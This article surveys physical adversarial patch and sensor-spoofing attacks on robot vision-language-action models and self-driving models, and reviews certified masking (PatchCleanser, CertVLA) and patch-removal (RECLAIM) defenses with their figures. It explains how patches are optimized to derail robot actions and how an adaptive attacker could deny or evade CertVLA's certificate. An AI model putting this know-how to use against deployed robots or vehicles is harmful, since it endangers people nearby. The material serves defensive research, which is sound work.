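# Defenses against physical patch and sensor attacks on robots and self-driving vehicles

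## How patches and false signals mislead robots and vehicles

Physical attacks on robots and self-driving vehicles change what the machine's sensors measure without altering its software. A printed pattern on a wall, an odd object on the road or a false radio signal gives the machine a wrong picture of its surroundings, and the machine acts on it. These attacks grew out of earlier work on image classifiers, in which a printed pattern could change the label a neural network gave a photograph. The defenses come from computer vision, control engineering and cryptography. Some hide parts of the camera image from the model, some compare one sensor's readings with another's, and some let a receiver check that a signal is genuine.

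### The control loop

An embodied controller is the software that turns sensor readings into the actions of a robot or vehicle. It runs in a loop in which a sensor takes a reading, a model computes an action, the motors carry it out, and the next reading reflects the result. A controller that moves a gripper five centimeters the wrong way must continue from there, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph starts afresh with the next. Developers often train controller models on recordings of successful demonstrations, which contain few scenes where something has already gone wrong. The first error therefore tends to put the machine in situations where its model is less reliable, which makes further errors more likely.

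Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested whether a simulated robot arm recovers after a misleading patch is pasted into its camera images and then removed. The arm ran at 20 control steps a second. After the patch had disturbed its actions for two seconds, the arm continued with clean images and succeeded in only 36.2% of attempts at long, multi-step tasks. Undisturbed runs, resumed at the same moment, all succeeded. To check whether the size of the errors explained the difference, the team also gave the arm random errors as large as those the patch had caused. The arm recovered in 89.9% of those attempts, and in 87.0% when the random errors all pointed the same way. Something about the patch's errors other than their size and consistent direction made them hard to undo, but the experiments do not establish what. Every failed run used up its allotted steps, and no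 object left the workspace, so a longer time limit might have rescued some of these runs.

### Controllers, sensors and simulators

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, is a frequent target of attacks. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual encoder that turns the image into numerical tokens, a language model that combines these with the words of the instruction, and a final stage that outputs the movement. For a typical arm, the movement is seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one to open or close it.

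End-to-end driving models similarly use one trained network to turn camera images into a planned path, whereas older systems pass results between separate modules for detection, prediction and planning. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) examined four planners that map the scene from above, score a fixed list of candidate paths against that map and return the highest-scoring path without a further safety check. A small shift in the scores can swap a safe path for a dangerous one. By changing pixel values in the front camera's image by at most 8 parts in 255, the team raised collision rates to between 25.8% and 50.7%. Unlike an attack with a printed patch, this one requires access to the camera feed.

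A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, which produces a 3D cloud of points. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Those signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them.

This research often uses two simulators, LIBERO and CARLA. LIBERO is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. It has four suites of ten tasks each, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the Long tasks combine several steps. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. CARLA simulates streets, traffic and pedestrians and renders what a car's sensors would record. Both simulators allow closed-loop tests, in which the controller's actions change what it senses next. Tests on stored images lack this feedback, so they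 miss the compounding that Wu and colleagues measured.

### Patches, shaped objects and injected signals

An adversarial patch is a bounded image region, such as a printed sticker, whose pattern an attacker has optimized to mislead a model. The attacker works out how changes to the pattern affect the model's output and keeps those that make it worse across many scenes and viewing angles. A flat patch works through its colors, so a laser sensor aimed at a poster on a wall still measures roughly the right distance to the wall.

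An object can be shaped so that its surfaces return laser pulses in a pattern the model misreads. The shape also alters the camera image, so a single object can mislead both the lidar and the camera at once.

Sensor spoofing means sending false physical signals, such as laser pulses or radio waves, into a sensor without changing the scene. A spoofed lidar can show a car on an empty road, and a spoofed satellite receiver can show a vehicle one street away from its true position.

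The attack route matters because few defenses cover more than one. Cryptography can show that a satellite sent a signal, but it can't expose a sticker, because the light a camera receives carries no signature to check. Covering part of the image can remove the sticker but doesn't stop a forged position.

### What patches have done to robots and driving models

UADA, the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack, is now a common benchmark for attacks on VLAs and for defenses. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* introduced it (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024; published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025). OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 small steps, so pushing a prediction into the neighboring step barely changes the arm's motion. UADA therefore optimizes the patch to pull the prediction toward the end of the range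 farthest from the correct action. In LIBERO, the average failure rate was 23.5% without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with UADA. In over 100 trials on a real arm, the printed patch succeeded slightly more than 43% of the time.

The simulated figure applies to an attacker with full access to the model or a closely related one. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which pixels matter. A black-box attacker lacks them and must either query the model and observe its outputs, or build the patch on another model and hope it transfers. UADA patches transfer poorly to other architectures. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, built a UADA patch on one version of OpenVLA and tested it on twelve models. The four OpenVLA versions failed in 92 to 100% of rollouts, but the eight models of two other architectures failed in only 6 to 25%,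 in some cases barely more often than with no patch.

Newer attacks have weakened that protection. A patch by Fu and colleagues targets the model's ability to locate its own arm in the image. It caused an average of 61.64% of rollouts to fail across the eleven models not used to build it, though the failure rate never passed 30% on one of the architectures. A patch by Lu and colleagues cut the success rate of a model not used to build it from 98.25% to 5.75%, while UADA cut it only to 41.25%. Transfer was easier in this case because that model was a retrained version of the OpenVLA model they had used to build the patch.

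*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test so far. The team optimized a patch on one robot model and placed it under the object the robot was to handle in the LIBERO benchmark. Four other models of differing designs succeeded in 93 to 99% of rollouts without a patch and in 24 to 50% with it, depending on the model and on which of two versions of the patch the team used. With an unoptimized patch of the same size in the same place, they succeeded in 76 to 92%. Since even an unoptimized patch does some harm, a defense tested without that control may seem to counter the attack when it only helps the robot cope with clutter. The team could also choose which part of a task failed by moving the patch. When they put it under the second of two objects, the arm usually finished with the first and then failed at the second.

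Printed patches also work on real robot arms, but less reliably. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), an arm told to pick up a toy bee picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. The Franka arm in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) stood still while a printed patch was in view and resumed its task once the patch was gone. This recovery does not contradict the lasting damage that Wu and colleagues found, because an arm that has only stopped has not disturbed anything and can continue where it left off.

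In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three driving models in the CARLA simulator by putting patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard. They had no access to the models' internals and built each patch from about 6,000 queries. The models recommended the unsafe action, such as accelerating toward a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it, in 73.5 to 76.0% of sampled frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3% without the patch. These rates measure unsafe recommendations, not crashes. Errors persisted for six to eight samples in a row at half-second intervals, so waiting for a few frames to agree would not have filtered them out.

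### Attackers who know the defense

A threat model states what the attacker knows and can change. For example, the attacker may be able to use any pattern, but only inside a square that fills 5% of the image. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must come after the defense is complete and be limited only by the threat model. An attacker with white-box access knows every parameter of a robot's model, but is not adaptive if they design a patch without accounting for the defensive filter in front of the model.

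Why a test against a fixed attack proves so little is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let *A* be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and *S*(*a*) the defended robot's success rate under attack *a*. Security depends on the worst case, the minimum of *S*(*a*) over all of *A*. A test with one ready-made attack *a*₀ yields *S*(*a*₀), and

min *S*(*a*) ≤ *S*(*a*₀).

A test against non-adaptive attacks, which are not tailored to the defense, gives only an upper limit on the defense's security. The true level may be anywhere below that limit, and an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that the test didn't include. Sometimes these are easy to find, because a defense can stop standard attacks by scrambling the gradients (the slopes an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel) without removing the patterns that fool the model. For reasons like this, *On Evaluating Adversarial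 Robustness* (2019) calls testing against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Newer attacks have also weakened patch defenses. In *IAP* (2025), the best of the earlier attacks compared succeeded in 11.6% of cases against SAC, a defense that finds and removes patches, while the paper's own less visible patch succeeded in 100%. In *SpaNN* (2025), a patch designed to evade one detector also weakened two others much more than their own papers had reported, though it lost some of its power to mislead. However, the benchmark in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks left one defense, PAD, largely unaffected.

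### What a defense guarantees and what it costs

An empirical defense is supported by tests against particular attacks. *RECLAIM* (2026), for example, reports that its patch removal raises a robot's success rate under the UADA attack from 0% to 52.92%. The second figure is an upper bound, because an untested attack could lower it. A certified defense has a proof that covers every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks not yet invented, so it provides a lower bound. That bound holds only under the proof's assumptions. A certificate for masking, for example, may cover any pattern up to a certain patch size but not larger patches. The proof may also guarantee only a correct output on one image, which does not ensure that the robot or vehicle completes its task.

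The strength of the evidence for an empirical defense depends partly on who attacked it. Withstanding an old, existing attack is the weakest evidence. Withstanding an adaptive attack by the defense's own designers is stronger, and withstanding one by outsiders motivated to break it is stronger still.

A defense can also reduce nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its task when nobody attacks. A robot whose success rate drops from 95% to 85% with the defense on fails three times as often. Defenses can also add hardware costs, such as a radar, a second camera, a faster processor or a new receiver in every vehicle.

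The longer a defense takes, the farther a vehicle or robot moves before it reacts. At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 m each second, so a defense that adds 200 ms of delay lets the car travel 3.3 m farther. A robot arm running at 20 steps a second takes four steps in the same time. Wu and colleagues retrained a model to cope with patches and switched it on at different moments after a patch had begun to take effect. On the long tasks, the retrained model rescued 47.4% of rollouts when switched on after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% after two seconds.

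Even a low error rate per frame can produce frequent false alarms. A camera at 20 frames a second delivers 72,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 72 false alarms an hour. If each one makes the car brake, nobody will keep the detector switched on. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would take an error rate of about 0.0014% per frame. Waiting for two flagged frames in a row may not help much, because successive frames are nearly identical and a shadow that sets off the detector once will probably do so again 50 ms later. If errors were independent, the wait would leave one false alarm in about 14 hours at the 0.1% error rate. The car also travels another 0.8 m during the wait.

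## Masking the image to certify actions: PatchCleanser and CertVLA

A patch influences a camera model only through the pixels it occupies, so once a blank rectangle covers those pixels, the model's output no longer depends on what the attacker printed. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so masking defenses try the rectangle in many positions and compare the outputs. With a suitable comparison rule, a defender can prove for some images that no patch up to a given size will mislead the model.

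*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides such a rule for image classifiers that give each picture one label. It always returns a label, whereas an earlier masking defense, Minority Reports, raised an alarm whenever the outputs disagreed, so an attacker could stop it from ever giving an answer. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to robots, which is harder because two robot actions rarely match exactly and each action changes what the camera sees next.

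### Two rounds of masks

Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. PatchCleanser uses a fixed set of masks that overlap enough for at least one to cover the whole patch, wherever it lies. In the first round, the classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. The labels usually agree on clean pictures, because a stop sign remains recognizable with a small part hidden.

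On the patched sign, the labels usually disagree. Most masks leave the patch visible, so most labels may be "speed limit", while a mask that covers the patch gives "stop". Because a majority vote would favor the attacker, PatchCleanser examines every mask whose label differs from the majority. It keeps that mask in place, adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and has the classifier label each resulting picture. If the first mask covers the patch, none of these pictures shows it and the labels should agree, so PatchCleanser returns their shared label. If the first mask misses the patch, some second mask will cover it and probably change the label, so PatchCleanser discards the first mask's label. If it discards all such labels, it returns the majority label from the first round.

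### Why the label is correct

Let *x* be the clean picture, *y* its correct label, and *F*(*x*; *m*₁, *m*₂) the classifier's label with masks *m*₁ and *m*₂ in place. The proof requires that

*F*(*x*; *m*₁, *m*₂) = *y* for every pair of masks in the set.

This includes pairs in which both masks are the same, which is equivalent to using a single mask. Let *x*′ be the same picture with a patch of permitted size, and let *c* be a mask that covers the patch. The two pictures differ only under *c*, so they are identical once *c* is applied. The classifier therefore labels *x*′ as *y* whenever *c* is applied, with or without a second mask.

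If the first round is unanimous, the shared label is *y*, because *c* was one of the masks. The same is true if a second round is unanimous, because *c* was also one of the second masks. Otherwise, PatchCleanser returns the majority label. If that label were wrong, mask *c*, which gave *y* in the first round, would have disagreed with the majority, and PatchCleanser would have examined it. All the labels in *c*'s second round were *y*, so PatchCleanser would have returned *y* instead of the majority label. The majority label must therefore be correct.

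This argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or what the attacker knows, so an adaptive attacker gains no advantage. But checking the condition requires a clean picture and its correct label, and a car approaching a sign has neither. Xiang and colleagues instead check it on a labeled test set. The share of pictures that pass, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on that set under every attack in the threat model. It can't be used to determine whether the sign ahead of a car is one of the protected cases.

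On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser labeled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly. The network it protected scored 84.8% without a defense, and earlier certified defenses had reached only about 55%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch that fills 2% of the picture and can lie anywhere. Another 21.8% of the pictures were labeled correctly when clean but had no certificate, so an attacker might be able to fool the classifier on those. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% when the patch filled 8% of the picture and to 20.5% when it filled a quarter.

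A street scene usually contains several objects, so a single label describes little of it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels.

### How many masks it takes

The masks must leave no gap through which part of a patch could show. Consider one row of pixels, with masks of width *M* placed every *s* pixels. A mask that starts at pixel *a* ends at pixel *a* + *M* − 1. A patch of width *P* that sticks out past this end starts at pixel *a* + *M* − *P* + 1 or later. The next mask starts at *a* + *s*, so it covers the patch only if *a* + *s* ≤ *a* + *M* − *P* + 1. This gives the covering condition

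*P* ≤ *M* − *s* + 1.

The same condition applies to the columns. If an image is 224 pixels wide and high, and masks 75 pixels wide are placed every 38 pixels, the largest patch that a single mask is sure to cover is 75 − 38 + 1 = 38 pixels wide. A square patch of that width takes up 2.9% of the image. The masks start at pixels 0, 38, 76, 114 and 149, with the last shifted back to end at the image's edge. A patch one pixel wider may not fit inside any mask. For example, a patch spanning pixels 37 to 75 extends past the first mask, which ends at pixel 74, and begins before the second, which starts at pixel 38.

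Five positions along each axis make 25 masks, so the model may have to produce 25 single-mask predictions and 25 × 25 = 625 double-mask predictions for one image. If all masks have the same fill color, their order doesn't matter, and applying the same mask a second time doesn't change the image. That leaves only 325 different masked images, so a program that stores its results can halve the number of predictions.

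Smaller masks hide less of the scene, but the defender needs more of them. With eight positions along each axis, masks 61 pixels wide cover the same 38-pixel patch. Each hides 7.4% of the image instead of 11.2%, but double-mask predictions rise from 625 to 4,096. Lu and colleagues tried denser sets of smaller masks on two robot models, and certified success rose for both.

### Faster masking and its price

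PatchCleanser is too slow for most moving machines. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that PatchCleanser processes 2.1 pictures a second on a workstation graphics card, compared with 191.7 for an undefended network of the same type. In the time PatchCleanser takes to process one picture, a robot arm running at 20 steps a second takes nine or ten steps, and a car at 60 km/h travels almost 8 m. The 2.1 figure is for clean pictures, on which the first round usually suffices. PatchCleanser's standard set has 36 masks, so an attacker who makes every mask yield a different label can force 1,296 predictions instead of 36, which greatly delays the label even though it may still be correct.

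*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without PatchCleanser's second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that each possible patch position is covered by several of them, six in the main experiments. The classifier labels the image once under each mask. If the labels disagree and one label occurs exactly six times, CertMask returns that label, on the assumption that it came from the six masks that covered the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The number of predictions grows linearly with the number of masks, *n*, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case grows with *n*². On ImageNet with a 2% patch, CertMask reached 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy.

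At these settings, CertMask makes more predictions than PatchCleanser on most clean pictures, despite its slower growth. CertMask used masks 48 pixels wide against patches 32 pixels wide, so a mask covers a patch only if the patch's center falls within a 16-pixel square in the middle of the mask. Covering each position three times horizontally and twice vertically takes 3 × 224/16 = 42 mask positions along one axis and 2 × 224/16 = 28 along the other. CertMask therefore needs 1,176 masks, and the same number of predictions, for every picture. PatchCleanser needs about 36 predictions on most clean pictures and 1,296 in the worst case.

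The certified accuracy is also open to doubt. The proofs in the extended version of *CertMask* (2025) show that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule picks the correct label. Suppose the six covering masks give the correct label, "stop", and so does a seventh that hides nearly all of the patch, while the other 1,169 give "speed limit". No label occurs exactly six times, so CertMask returns the wrong majority label. Without a proof that excludes such cases, the 75.5% is less well supported than PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

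PatchCURE saves time by moving the masks inside the network. A vision network processes a picture in layers. In a standard vision transformer (a common type), each intermediate value can depend on the whole picture, so one patch may corrupt all of them. Xiang and colleagues restricted the early layers so that each value depends on only one part of the picture. If the parts are squares 32 pixels wide, a patch of the same width can touch at most four of the 49 squares. The network computes the early layers once. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to the intermediate values instead of the pixels, so only the remaining layers have to run again for each mask. Restricting more layers makes the defense faster but the network less accurate, because more of the processing uses only separate parts of the picture.

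The following figures are for ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser's accuracy is slightly lower than in its own paper, where the network was trained on additional data.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
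| PatchCURE, an intermediate version | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE removes almost all of the delay, but its clean accuracy is 5.4 percentage points lower than with no defense, and its certified accuracy is 16.9 points lower than PatchCleanser's. The loss of clean accuracy matters more than its size suggests, because it affects the machine all the time, even though an attack may never happen.

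### From equal labels to similar actions

PatchCleanser's rule depends on whether labels are equal. A robot's actions are continuous numbers that shift a little whenever a mask hides part of the scene, so a test for equality would fail on nearly every clean image. CertVLA instead accepts actions that are close to each other, and defines "close" by how much the robot's actions vary when there is no attack.

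The VLAs that CertVLA protects return a chunk of several future steps at each query, and the robot carries out some of these before it queries the model again. CertVLA first obtains a chunk *B* with one mask in place, called the anchor. It then adds a second mask, obtains a chunk *A* and measures the distance between the two. For each pair of corresponding numbers *a* and *b*, whose permitted range runs from *lo* to *hi*, it divides the difference by the largest difference possible from *b*. The distance is the average over all coordinates and all steps to be carried out:

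*d*(*A*, *B*) = average of |*a* − *b*| / max(*hi* − *b*, *b* − *lo*).

For example, if a coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and changes from 0.5 to 0.2, it contributes 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. The average can hide a large error in a single number. Seven coordinates over eight steps give 56 numbers, so a gripper command that flips from closed to open in one step adds only 1/56, or about 0.018, to the distance, even though the robot may drop what it is holding.

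Some masks disturb the robot more than others. A mask over the gripper changes the action more than one over an empty part of the table, so one fixed limit would be too strict for some pairs of masks and too loose for others. Lu and colleagues therefore record the distances for every pair of masks during clean episodes. For first mask *i* and second mask *j*, they take the value that 95% of these distances do not exceed, *Q*ᵢⱼ, as that pair's normal scale. The normalized distance is

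*z*ᵢⱼ = *d*(*A*ᵢⱼ, *A*ᵢ) / (*Q*ᵢⱼ + ε),

where *A*ᵢ is the anchor for mask *i*, *A*ᵢⱼ is the chunk with both masks in place, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means that the second mask changed the action about as much as it does in the more extreme clean cases.

CertVLA accepts an anchor only if *z*ᵢⱼ stays at or below a threshold τ for every second mask. One acceptable anchor is enough for a query, but every query in an episode must have one. The smallest threshold at which an episode passes is its score,

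*S* = max over queries of (min over first masks *i* of (max over second masks *j* of *z*ᵢⱼ)).

In a toy case with two masks, adding the second mask to the first gives 1.4, and adding the first to the second gives 1.1. The second mask is the better anchor, so the query scores 1.1. If the only other query in the episode scores 0.7, the episode scores 1.1.

### Setting the threshold

Lu and colleagues choose τ by conformal calibration, which uses a sample of past scores to set a limit that a new score will exceed at no more than a chosen rate. They score *n* clean episodes that they did not use for the scales *Q*ᵢⱼ, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted rejection rate α, τ is the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, τ is the 95th smallest score.

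The method assumes that a new clean episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so whatever the distribution of the scores, it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score. This guarantee limits how often CertVLA rejects a clean episode, but it does not give the probability that an attack will fail.

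The main results use α = 0.5, which makes τ roughly the median clean score, so CertVLA is guaranteed to accept only half of all clean episodes. Because it may reject the other half, an operator could not treat a missing certificate as a sign of attack. A smaller α would raise the share of accepted episodes, but it would also raise τ and allow certified actions to differ more from the patch-free ones.

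### Certifying a whole rollout

Like PatchCleanser's proof, the certificate relies on a mask *c* that covers the patch. When *c* is the second mask, the patch is completely hidden, whichever mask came first, so the model returns the same action as it would for the same masked scene without the patch. An accepted anchor is close to the actions for all second masks, including *c*, so the action the robot carries out is within a known distance of a patch-free prediction.

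The anchor's own mask may leave the patch in full view, in which case the patch can still influence the robot's action, but only within the tolerance. CertVLA doesn't require identifying which mask is *c* or having a correct answer to compare with, so unlike PatchCleanser, it can issue a certificate while the robot is working.

Two of the tested models, π₀ and π₀.₅ from Physical Intelligence, generate actions by flow matching, which turns random numbers into an action step by step. These models produce identical actions from identical images only if the random numbers are also the same, so the guarantee requires the defender to keep those numbers fixed.

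CertVLA certifies a rollout if it accepts an anchor at every query. The argument applies to each query separately, so the patch may move across the image between queries, as it will when the camera moves. If each query passed independently with a probability of 99%, all 30 queries of a rollout would pass only 74% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on whole episodes.

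The certificate does not establish that the robot completes its task. For that, Lu and colleagues also assume "dual-mask rollout correctness", which means that any rollout succeeds if all its actions stay within the tolerance of some patch-free double-mask prediction. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker could push every action in the same direction while staying inside the tolerance, and the small errors would add up. Wu and colleagues found that a patch's errors are harder to undo than random ones of the same size, which is a reason for concern. Lu and colleagues did check that their models still work with randomly placed masks, but this does not test errors chosen by an attacker. The number of rollouts that received a certificate and then failed would be a more direct test, but the published success rates leave these cases out.

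### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Lu and colleagues tested four models on LIBERO's four suites. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA retrained to output chunks of actions. The patches came from Wang and colleagues and from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, which has the same lead author as *CertVLA*. A second set of attacks put adversarial textures on objects. The figures in the table are averages over the four suites, and "certified" means the rollout succeeded and had a certificate for every query.

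| Model | Success under patches | Certified, patches | Success under textures | Certified, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| π₀ | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

Some results were well below the averages. On the Spatial suite, π₀ completed 82% of the patched rollouts but only 36% with a certificate. On the Long suite, the two OpenVLA models reached only 37% and 40% against object textures. This may be because a mask large enough to hide a textured object also hides the thing the robot must pick up.

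The main results do not include the models' success rates without CertVLA, so it is unclear how much it recovered. In Wang and colleagues' tests, UADA made OpenVLA fail every time. If the patches were as strong here, 94% is a large recovery. Lu and colleagues also do not report how often the defended models succeed when no patch is present, so any loss in normal performance is unknown.

The promised 50% is also a poor guide to how often these robots obtained a certificate. Conformal calibration with α = 0.5 guarantees that at least half of new clean episodes are accepted, and if no two scores are equal, it accepts close to half. Yet OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of its attacked rollouts with a certificate, even though an attack should make agreement harder. The calibration episodes probably differed from the test rollouts. For example, a defended robot carries out masked predictions, so it follows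 a different path from an undefended one. With few calibration episodes, the threshold could also have come out high by chance.

For the physical test, Lu and colleagues had one arm of a two-armed robot pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. The arm ran π₀.₅ with one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist. It succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with a printed patch, and 60% with the patch and CertVLA. Only 30% were certified successes. Each condition had ten trials, so the improvement from 40% to 60% was six successes instead of four. If the defense had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 66% of the time. The simulated results are much stronger evidence that the method helps.

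Latency figures are also missing. CertVLA stops as soon as it finds an acceptable anchor, but with the set of 25 masks worked out above, it still needs at least 26 predictions per query (one single-mask and 25 double-mask). If the robot takes 20 steps a second and queries the model every eight steps, it has 0.4 seconds per query. That leaves 15 ms for each of the 26 predictions if they run one after another, or 0.6 ms each in the worst case of 650 predictions. Running many predictions in parallel would help but require more hardware. Slow predictions don't lower the success rates on LIBERO because a simulator can wait for the model, but a real arm must pause or act on an old image. Defenses that locate the patch and remove only that region need far fewer predictions, but they offer no comparable proof.

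### What the certificate leaves to the attacker

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1% holds against every patch within the size limit. CertVLA's certified success rates, by contrast, measure how often the robot succeeded with a certificate under the particular attacks tested, and another attack could lower them. The proof guarantees only that the actions are close to patch-free predictions whenever CertVLA issues a certificate, not that it will issue one.

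An attacker may therefore try to prevent certification by making the predictions disagree. CertVLA then continues with an uncertified fallback, using the anchor with the lowest disagreement recorded so far. To save time, however, it stops checking an anchor as soon as one distance exceeds the threshold. It can therefore choose an anchor that narrowly failed its first comparison, even if later comparisons would have exceeded the threshold by much more. The chosen mask may also leave the patch visible. None of the reported attacks targeted this fallback, so the success rates in the table are only upper bounds. Stopping the arm instead would avoid acting on a suspect prediction, but it would let the attacker halt the robot at will.

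A stricter test during calibration could prevent some denials. CertVLA requires only one acceptable anchor on a clean image, and that anchor's mask may not cover where the attacker later puts a patch. If every anchor were acceptable on the clean image, the attacker could not deny the certificate at that moment, because the anchor for the covering mask *c* contains no patch pixels and all its comparisons would come out as they did on the clean image. This stricter test would match PatchCleanser's requirement that all pairs of masks give the correct label. Fewer clean images would pass it unless the threshold were raised.

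The size limit applies to the patch's size in the image, which grows as the camera approaches the printed sticker. For a wrist camera with a 70° field of view and an image 224 pixels wide, a sticker 5 cm wide fills more than 38 pixels once the camera is closer than about 21 cm. The camera will often come that close when the gripper reaches for an object beside the sticker. Then no mask in the set above is guaranteed to cover the patch, and all the masked predictions may agree on an action that the attacker chose. CertVLA cannot detect that the patch is too large, so it could certify that action.

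## Finding and removing the patch: RECLAIM and a benchmark of detector defenses

A defense can also search for the patch, cover or repaint that part of the image, and run the model on the result. This leaves most of the scene visible and requires no limit on patch size. Unlike certified masking, it offers no guarantee, because it can miss the patch or erase something the robot needs to see.

*RECLAIM* describes a removal defense for robot arms that uses the VLA's own responses to find the patch and leaves the model unchanged. Most older removal defenses protect object detectors, which draw boxes around people or cars in single images.

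### Looking for steady attention

The vision part of a VLA divides the image into a grid of squares and gives each an attention weight, which roughly measures how much that square influences the model's summary of the scene. Patches tend to attract attention, but so do the gripper and the object it is reaching for. RECLAIM therefore looks for squares whose attention is steady as well as high. It keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ for each square and computes

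*S* = μ / (σ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A square with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.002 scores about 10. A square with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores only about 2, although it receives twice as much attention on average.

RECLAIM then discounts attention drawn by the robot itself. It uses the joint angles and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm and gripper appear in the image. It multiplies each square's score by exp(−*G*), where *G* ranges from 0 for a square with no robot in it to 1 for a square the robot fills, so a filled square keeps about 37% of its score. RECLAIM groups neighboring squares that still have high scores into boxes and examines up to five of them.

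### Trying out edits on the model

A box may contain a bowl that the robot has to pick up, so RECLAIM tests what happens when it changes the box. It has nine edits to choose from, including blurring, blending toward gray, and inpainting, which fills the box from its edges inward with the surrounding colors. The VLA processes each edited image, and RECLAIM records how much attention the box still attracts. If the box's share falls from *m*₀ to *m*, the relative reduction is *r* = (*m*₀ − *m*)/*m*₀. The edit's score is

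*J* = *r* + 0.3 · Δ*H* / (*s* + |Δ*H*|),

where Δ*H* is the drop in the model's uncertainty about its next action, and *s* is a scale set on normal images. If an edit cuts the box's share of attention from 30% to 6%, *r* is 0.8. If uncertainty also falls by exactly *s*, the edit gains another 0.15 and scores 0.95. Uncertainty can never change the score by more than 0.3, so attention decides most comparisons.

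Erasing the bowl would also reduce the attention on its box. As a safeguard, RECLAIM accepts an edit only if a different kind of edit to the same box leaves the model's attention similarly distributed over the rest of the image. The reasoning is that blurring a patch and painting over it should both shift the model's attention to the same places. But two ways of erasing a bowl could also produce similar attention patterns, so this check can't reliably protect the objects the robot needs. If no edit qualifies, the VLA receives the original image.

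### Keeping an edit that works

RECLAIM runs this full search once every 20 control steps. Between searches, it applies the chosen edit to each new image, unless the arm moves into the box or the model no longer produces a usable action. It also keeps up to three recently chosen edits for 120 steps. At the next search, it scores these edits against the new proposals on the current image.

A patch that comes into view just after a search can therefore affect the robot for up to 19 steps. The tests did not cover this case, because the patch was present from the start of every rollout. The patch also stayed at the same place in the image, which suits a method that looks for steady attention and reuses old boxes. A printed patch seen by a camera on the robot's wrist would move across the image.

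### Success under four attacks

RECLAIM tests OpenVLA on all 40 LIBERO tasks, with two starting states per task and three patch positions, for 240 rollouts per attack. Among the attacks, UPA comes from the same paper as UADA and steers the arm in a wrong direction. EDPA disturbs the features that link the image to the instruction, and RFAS is the transferable patch of Lu and colleagues.

| Attack | Success without defense | Success with RECLAIM |
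|---|---|---|
| UADA | 0% | 52.92% |
| EDPA | 3.33% | 53.75% |
| RFAS | 0% | 54.58% |
| UPA | 8.75% | 38.33% |

OpenVLA succeeded in 68.75% of rollouts without a patch, so RECLAIM recovered about 77% of the success rate lost to UADA. The recovery was uneven, with 70% success on the Object suite but only 38.33% on Spatial and Long. RECLAIM helped much less on NORA, a smaller VLA, raising success under UADA from 37.08% to 40.12%, compared with 61.25% without a patch.

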